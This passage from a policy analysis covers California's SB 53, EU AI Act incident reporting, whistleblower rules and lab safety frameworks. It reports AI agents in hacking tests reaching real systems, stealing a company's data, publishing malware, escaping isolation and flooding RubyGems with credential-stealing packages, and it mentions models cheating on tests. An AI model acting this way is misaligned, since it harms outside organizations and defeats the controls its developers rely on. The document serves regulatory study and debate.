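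The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, although Anthropic had told them they did not. They had not broken out of a sealed environment. Each model was playing a hacking game against an invented target and treated the real systems it found as part of the game.

The models differed in how they responded to signs that the systems were real. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but continued, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, reasoned that it was not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

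None of these incidents appears reportable under SB 53. Anthropic described stolen credentials and data, but no injuries or billion-dollar damage. The deception category fits these incidents less well than it fits the OpenAI hack, because the models used an open connection and Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape.

Anthropic's account also changed. On July 30 it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give a model the right aims and limits. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said they reflected poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then Anthropic was also examining a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access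 for a test and the model took unauthorized actions online. A regulator who received only the July version would have read that the main problem was a badly configured test environment, and SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to correct it.

The way these incidents came to light points to a problem with the law's confidentiality rules. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report with Cal OES, officials could not have passed the warning to Anthropic under SB 53, and the affected organizations might still not know that anyone had broken in. A redesigned reporting duty would need a way to warn other developers as well as a lower threshold.

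### The same facts under European law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act. The act requires their developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Commission has published a template for these reports. A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

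LawAI applied the European duty to the facts of the hack and found that Europe may not have solved the problem California overlooked. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and "property" in this part of the act seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI had nothing to report in Europe either. California's definition is broader on this point, but the difference does not matter here because of the $1 billion threshold.

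The Commission filled the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. A code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar rule that covers breaches to which a model contributed only indirectly. Neither requires such a breach to cause an injury or a minimum amount of damage. LawAI argues that both cover cases where the model is the attacker, and it cites the number of agents and their escape from isolation as signs that this breach was serious. But the guidelines and the code don't bind the courts, so another company could read the act more narrowly.

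European law is also weaker than SB 53 on models that stay inside a company. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model behind most of the hack was never on that market. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol probably brought the incident within the act, though OpenAI released Sol only after the agents had started misbehaving. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office. SB 53 does not limit incident reports to released models, and it requires developers to state whether an incident involved internal use.

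Other incidents test the European duty better, because they attracted less attention at the time. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

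Europe's regulator received a report on the Hugging Face hack, while California's law did not require one. Europe does better here mainly because its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, whereas SB 53 mostly covers only the worst consequences of a breach. If California wrote a similar definition into the statute, it would be firmer than Europe's, which depends on nonbinding guidance.

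### Whether the threshold should be so high

Nobody outside the state government can yet say how the reporting duty has worked, because the public won't know how many reports developers have filed until Cal OES produces its first yearly summary, due from January 2027. A total of zero would still be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing reportable happened or that a company decided a reportable event didn't qualify. The summary would also leave out events that fell below the reporting threshold.

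A Cal OES spokesperson defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, because if developers had to report every odd thing a model did, officials would struggle to find the dangerous cases among the trivial ones. AI models cheat on tests often enough to make this a real risk. Anthropic said that in one month-long review it flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

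But California could require many more reports than it does now without reaching that point. Anthropic found six break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. According to the complaint in the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all of those incidents had happened in one year and the law had required a report on each, Cal OES would have received one or two a week from OpenAI. An office with a few technical staff could read that many. A rule limited to cases where a model gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems would produce fewer reports.

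Defenders of the threshold can also argue that a state office holding detailed accounts of how models had escaped would attract hackers, especially before the flaws were fixed. This is a strong argument against publishing every report immediately, but a much weaker one against telling the state, because SB 53 already keeps reports confidential and requires only a short statement. A developer could send that statement within days and supply the technical details after fixing the flaws.

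The high threshold has these benefits, but it also deprives the state of nearly all information about near misses, events that could have done serious harm but happened not to. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator that hears only about them learns little until serious harm has occurred. A near miss can expose the same weakness while there is still time to correct it. LawAI recommends requiring reports on near misses, and on events such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not any harm results.

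If SB 53 had required a report within 15 days whenever a model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet, a report on what the OpenAI team saw in late May would have been due at Cal OES by mid-June, about a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, and it might have done nothing with the report. The requirement would probably have been more useful inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to decide whether the event was reportable, most likely with a lawyer and a senior manager. The people who handled the July 5 incident might then have known about the messages before they let the tests resume.

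## Whistleblower protection and whom it covers

Companies write most of what the public and the state learn under SB 53. If a transparency report leaves out a bad test result, an outsider can rarely tell. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only public benchmarks with which to challenge OpenAI's claim that its tests had found no long-range autonomy. An employee who had seen those tests could have told the attorney general whether they supported the claim. Insiders may also learn of a problem first. In late May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet.

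*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes a US Senate hearing in September 2024 at which former employees of AI companies explained the risks of speaking up. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, said that a whistleblower stands alone "against a company making a ton of money." William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, said that departing staff risked losing their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed.

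### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, separate from the law's publishing and reporting duties. The rules bar any frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for a protected report, or from using a contract or policy to prevent one.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Labor Code defines these incidents a little more widely than the rules on company reports. For example, a theft of model weights counts if it causes a loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. Anyone who works on information security could therefore argue that they are covered. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could limit the term to the few who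 deal with catastrophic risk.

To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The danger can lie in the future, and the company need not have broken any law. The danger can also come from a model too small to be a frontier model, as the research model behind the Hugging Face hack may have been.

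But the usual threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage still applies, so an employee who expects a model to help kill 30 people can't rely on this protection unless the company has also broken the transparency rules. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, because nobody can confidently estimate the toll of a new kind of risk. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could leave out concerns about military uses of a model.

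Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law. He may pass the warning to other parts of government, and his public nuisance claim against OpenAI suggests that he might also look for another law to use.

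Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise the same concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. Receiving these reports would make it hard for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the concerns.

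An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under SB 53. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company fired them. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from finding out who wrote a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

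An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under rules of proof that favor employees. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

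Lawyers disagree about what else the employee can recover. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employees may seek damages for any harm they suffered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law's text for not including compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over the issue.

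Greenberg Traurig also suggests that the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation for retaliation, but SB 53's penalty clause does not list retaliation. The clause would probably apply only if the company had promised in its safety framework not to retaliate. Without such a promise, the maximum state penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, or about what a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes.

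### SB 1047 and New York's general law

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have protected more people than SB 53 does. Any employee of a covered developer could have told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Contractors' staff could also have used the developer's internal channel. The attorney general could have published a complaint if doing so served the public interest, after redacting confidential or dangerous details. SB 53 is broader only in who may receive a report, because it adds federal authorities and people inside the company.

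New York's bill began with similar protection. When Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered employees and officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical harm. A developer that retaliated would have owed the victim up to $10,000 per violation. The Senate and Assembly passed the bill that June without this section. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to Hochul's amendment of March 2026, but the section was already gone when the bill passed nine months earlier.

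The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the final RAISE Act probably left out whistleblower protections because New York's existing law might already provide them. That law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It applies in every industry and includes former employees and individual independent contractors (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, 2022). They may report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," with no minimum number of victims. A court can order the employer to reinstate them, pay lost wages and, if the violation was willful, pay punitive damages.

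New York's whistleblower law, Section 740, usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body. This is a drawback for employees who distrust their employer, though they can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the company would destroy evidence. The law also doesn't require an anonymous channel or regular reports to directors. It is unlikely to help people employed under California law, including many at the leading AI companies.

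### Three people who see the same danger

Birch, the imaginary developer, is about to release a new model. It has promised only that it "may" test whether a model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Three people have good reason to think the new model could help someone start a deadly epidemic. Birch has made no false statements and broken no law. Each person warns the attorney general, and Birch dismisses all three.

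| Who gives the warning | SB 53 | Ordinary California law | SB 1047 | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluator on Birch's staff | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| An engineer on Birch's photo-editing app | Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A freelance tester whom Birch hired to look for biological risks | Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |

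*The New York column assumes that the person works under New York law and either told a supervisor first or qualified for an exception.*

SB 53 helps the evaluator most. She is clearly a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would not have protected her, because it covers reports of legal violations and Birch has committed none.

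The engineer found the test results in a shared folder. She is not responsible for catastrophic risk, so SB 53 does not protect her warning, and neither does section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. She could give the results to the evaluator, who could report them, but SB 53 would not stop Birch from punishing the engineer for sharing them.

She would be much better protected at Alder, the rival that promised to run the pathogen test before every release. If Alder skipped the test, it would violate its own framework and therefore SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a major success of the law, because employees can now report a misleading safety claim or a concealed incident as a legal violation. However,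 if a company's framework is vague, most of its employees can safely report less.

The freelance tester would have no clear protection at either company, because section 1102.5 also covers only employees. If he worked full time for one developer on a long contract, he could argue in court that he was an employee, but having to rely on that argument could deter him from calling the attorney general. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so limiting protection to employees excludes some of the people most likely to notice a dangerous model.

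SB 53 would also give an outside evaluation firm no remedy if it warned the state about a developer and the developer stopped hiring it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that such firms are the best placed to oversee models because they do not face the same conflicting incentives as the companies' own staff. But they depend on the companies for access, as METR and Redwood Research did when they studied the Hugging Face hack.

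### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected all three people. Winshell found that those drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025 narrowed the protection to covered employees. Two groups that had supported an early draft, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, told him they were unhappy with the result. Newsom's expert group had also favored including contractors and third parties.

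Legislators had some warning of the change. The late amendments sent the bill back to an Assembly committee for a hearing on September 11, where each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, lists the removal of contractors among the recent amendments. It does not list the removal of most employees, and its summary of the main provisions describes the protection as applying to "an employee." A member who read only those parts could have missed the larger change.

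Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to Winshell. He argued that if the protections covered too many people, more people might use them unfairly against the companies. He wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and disputes with whistleblowers.

His concern about unfair reports has some merit, since each one could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit against a company. His argument about trade secrets is weaker. SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. The same protection would not have given the photo-app engineer a right to take Birch's secrets to a reporter.

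Soon after the bill passed, Wiener told Winshell that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. That November he said he thought the law protected employees who spoke up before or after harm occurred. Winshell disagreed, writing that except for predicted catastrophes, an incident must already have caused injury or death. But SB 53 uses the list of critical safety incidents to define who is covered, and does not limit their reports to those incidents. A covered employee can report a breach of the transparency rules, or the danger of a catastrophe, before anyone is hurt. Winshell has a stronger case on smaller dangers, and in his comparison with federal aviation, rail and motor vehicle laws, which protect contractors and allow reports of any safety hazard.

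Industry groups thought even the narrowed version went too far. In a letter that the California Legislature quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing law already covered AI safety, and that researchers could disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. But the groups also wrote that existing protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal," so those protections would not cover the evaluator at Birch, which has done nothing illegal.

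Winshell feared that other states would copy California's narrow version, although lawmakers have since written stronger provisions in Illinois and in California's AB 1.

California has not yet published a count of whistleblower reports made under SB 53. The attorney general's annual summaries begin in January 2027, and they do not have to include warnings that employees raised only through a company's internal channel, or reports that employees outside the covered group make under section 1102.5.

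## The argument that codifying voluntary practice sets a floor

The leading AI companies published safety frameworks and reports on their models before any state required them to. Critics see this overlap as a sign that SB 53 asks for little, while defenders answer that existing practice needed protection. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company can drop a voluntary safety commitment whenever it likes.
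2. Competition pushes companies to drop such commitments.
3. A statute makes dropping them costly, or at least visible, and brings in companies that lagged behind.
4. A law that codifies voluntary practice therefore preserves the safety practice that already exists.

Anthropic has made this case most directly. In September 2025 it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported. On December 19, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later," when models are more capable or competition is fiercer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* focuses on companies that lag behind, arguing that SB 53 levels the playing field by codifying what major companies already claim to do. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive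 rules can, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) favor letting companies design their own risk management and having government bodies check their claims. This is closer to the recommendations of Newsom's expert group than to the enacted law, which no longer included compulsory audits. Two contributors to the report have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services.

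### Which promises competition wears down

Companies were already weakening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies, found revisions that made some commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Most companies kept their discretion over serious steps such as pausing development by writing that they "may consider" them. Several also measured their own risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their commitments.

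A voluntary commitment can still change what a company does while it lasts. Anthropic published its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company says the policy pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of safeguards that includes those filters, and it has kept the set in place.

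Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 policy, the kind of "race to the top" it had hoped for. But a company can easily copy a framework, whereas it can lose its place in the market by holding back a finished model. Semafor reported that an executive, explaining Anthropic's 2026 policy change to TIME, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

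The pressure shows most clearly in promises of restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their danger thresholds. SB 53 never made such pledges compulsory and mainly protects publication, which companies have less reason to give up. Still, the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think suggests that a company in a hurry can let publication slip too.

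### The laggards before and after SB 53

If SB 53 brought in laggards, some companies should have published their first safety framework because of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that already had one in December 2025. Brookings, which estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five are on METR's list, as are Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

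Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, so a company could have published a framework in anticipation of the law. But xAI, one of the weaker American developers, had a framework by August 2025, before the bill passed. Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. The law therefore does not seem to have led any company to publish its first framework in the law's first two months.

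It did contribute to longer documents and additional ones:

| Company | Framework before 2026 | What it added around the time SB 53 took effect | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from September 2023 | A separate legal framework, December 2025 | B– |
| OpenAI | Yes | A separate legal framework, May 2026 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | C |
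| Meta | Yes | More detail on how it identifies risks | C– |
| xAI | Yes, by August 2025 | A fuller framework | D |

*The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, as do the entries on what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI added.*

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their new documents for SB 53 and other laws. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks at all five companies to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so SB 53 accounts for only part of the change.

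The frameworks companies had before SB 53 were weak. Just before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

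They also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. A legislature could therefore have written a much more demanding law by codifying the best existing practice on each subject. SB 53 instead codified what the companies had in common, which was mostly having a framework.

By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts still found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The panel was unlikely to be biased against SB 53, since one member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored the law. The panel and SaferAI used different scales, so comparing their grades can't show whether the frameworks improved between the two assessments.

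xAI is the closest thing to a laggard among the companies in the table. It published a fuller framework, but its overall grade fell from D to F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with SB 53, because the overall grade also covers matters such as privacy and military use. A more relevant finding is that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and SB 53 doesn't require one.

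The companies without a full published framework were Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, had promised one in Seoul in 2024, which shows that voluntary promises may not be kept. But all four are foreign, and California would have to show that a company was a large frontier developer to hold it to SB 53's framework requirement.

The law may have more effect on future laggards. If a start-up grows into a large frontier developer in 2028, it will have to publish a framework even if it does not care about its reputation among safety researchers. None of the five companies in the table has withdrawn its framework, but they might have kept them without the law.

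### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the floor argument most directly, and its own policy change is the most difficult case for that argument. On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten version 3.0. The new version removed a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

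In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still makes two narrower promises. It promises to delay its most powerful models if it has a clear lead over all competitors but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay them if every close competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

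Anthropic also dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models' weights against theft by the most capable governments, and made this protection a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in limited cases, and to grade itself publicly against a list of nonbinding safety goals.

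Anthropic justified giving up the promise mainly by citing competition. It argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen," so it gave up the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure. It also cited slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

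The old promise was weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency." From the second version, published in October 2024, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they came to view the rewrite more favorably. They still saw a drawback in losing the promise, because a company that released a model despite it would have faced public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators.

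SB 53 could not have prevented this change. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law did not require the company to disclose the change unless a court treated that policy as part of its legal framework despite the label. Even if the promise had been in the legal framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the revised version within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic's own rule was stricter than the statute, since it required the company to publish a revised policy by the day it took effect and to log the differences.

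Anthropic can fairly answer that it never said SB 53 would preserve the pause. In its December post, the commitments it said companies could no longer quietly abandon were "transparency practices," such as publishing frameworks and system cards. Anthropic also made the February change openly, publishing the new text with a long explanation. But it did so under its own rules, so the episode is little evidence of how SB 53 would work on a company that preferred not to disclose such a change.

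In April, Anthropic added a sentence to the policy saying it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Every company has that freedom, but Anthropic had removed its public promise to use it when it rewrote the policy in February.

Other companies have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's report says that four companies weakened their pause pledges, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. It recommends that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

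These changes are good evidence that competition weakens safety promises. They are also evidence against the claim that SB 53 preserves existing practice, because the law leaves out the promises under the most pressure. If Anthropic gave up its promise because rivals might not show the same restraint, a legal duty on all developers would address that concern, at least among companies the law can reach. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for stronger regulation.

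### What the floor supports

SB 53 sets a floor by requiring companies to have a safety framework, cover certain subjects in it and describe it honestly, but it doesn't specify how strict the framework must be. In February, Anthropic would have had to break the law to stop reporting on its new models, but it could drop its promise to pause by revising its framework.

The floor extends to which risks a company's framework covers. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic also removed radiological risks, nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy, without explaining why in the policy. The compliance framework it had published in December covers all three, and Anthropic would find it hard to delete them there because they fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

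*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from writing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This is slightly exaggerated, since the company would still have to address all ten required topics, however thinly, and such a candid framework would alarm customers and legislators.

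SB 53 contains no duty of care, so Brookings overstates the law when it says that the catastrophic risk standard creates one that regulators and courts can evaluate.

### Whether stricter standards would have aged badly

Defenders of SB 53 reply that a legal floor on how strict companies' policies must be would soon have been at the wrong level. Two rules in Anthropic's 2023 policy are good examples. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate autonomously at a certain level, but a year later the company concluded that this level of ability did not call for them. The policy also required comprehensive tests every three months, which the company changed to every six after finding that the shorter interval made its teams rush. If a legislature had copied the policy into a statute, both rules would have stayed in force until legislators changed them.

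Biological risk shows why a legal threshold can be hard to write. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A law based on the quick tests might have restricted models that posed little danger, and regulators who waited for laboratory trials would have assessed each model too late.

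In these examples, Anthropic was setting its own obligations, and both changes to the 2023 rules made them lighter. Anthropic may well have been right each time, and it published its reasons. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies revise their frameworks without explaining why, outsiders struggle to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. SB 53 should ease this problem for the frameworks it requires, because companies must justify their changes.

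Transparency laws can also become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure to rigid technical requirements, but still warns that SB 53's computing threshold can drift. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in 2029 could match a 2025 model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many and far below the threshold.

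Particular tests and safeguards go out of date, which is a strong argument against writing them into a statute. But legislators could still have been strict by requiring a result and leaving the method open, as SB 1047 did with its duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's new policy recommends a similar approach for the industry. The company found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Such a standard can keep up with the science, provided someone other than the developer judges the argument. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide which arguments are adequate.

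The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would license independent organizations to assess whether each very large developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill. An outside auditor would separately certify that the company followed its framework. The bill would contain no detailed technical standards.

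Few organizations are ready to do this work. Anthropic calls its plan for outside review an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. This shortage was a reasonable objection to requiring outside judgment immediately in 2025, but a law can help such organizations develop. The audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 would have given auditors years to prepare and guaranteed them clients, though only for compliance checks.

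## The argument that the laws legitimize weak self-regulation

A company that meets an undemanding legal standard can still say it obeys the law. Birch, the imaginary developer that promised only that it "may" test whether its models can help with pathogens, could release an untested model and truthfully tell customers that it complies with California's AI safety statute, SB 53. Critics of the law fear that customers, reporters and legislators will take this to mean the model is safe.

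Companies write the standards in their own frameworks. Critics argue that by requiring these documents, the state makes them look sufficient whatever they contain, and that people who believe the state has dealt with a problem stop asking it to do more. On this view, a weak law can be worse than no law, because people would keep pressing the state to fill an obvious gap. Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047 and warned of "a false sense of security."

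Different critics have made different parts of this argument, and many do not reach its conclusion. Someone can think the frameworks are weak and still prefer them to nothing. To show that SB 53 does harm, a critic also needs evidence that it reduces demand for stronger rules.

### "Disclosure of intentions"

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) rates SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI. The law scored highest on transparency, security and cooperation, with a 2 ("partial") for each. Five principles, including safety and accountability, got a 1 ("vague"), partly because the law does not ban dangerous releases, require an audit or create a dedicated regulator. Data stewardship and explainability got zero. The analysis concludes that the principles call for verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely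 provides disclosure of intentions."

That phrase describes the frameworks better than it describes the whole law, which also requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish summaries of their risk assessment results. The state has no routine way to check any of this. Some of the low marks also have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, the zero for data stewardship partly reflects the absence of rules on intellectual property in training data.

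Stanford Law School described SB 53 as "foundational but limited," not as worse than nothing. It noted that SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance, but that California had rejected its provisions.

OpenAI has conceded part of the critics' case. Almost a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He was arguing for a federal law, which gave him a reason to stress how little the existing laws do, but he was also describing the freedom his own company had.

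### The chemical industry's experiment

Chemical companies tried something much like safety frameworks in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to join.

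*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by King and Lenox, describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, and in principle it could have met the requirement with a program to use less office paper. Companies graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," had never expelled a member for falling short.

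King and Lenox tested whether members of the program cleaned up faster than similar companies outside it, using government records on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business.

Members of the program started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That gap was not significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed out.

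The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The program also covered preparation for accidents, which is hard to judge from emissions data.

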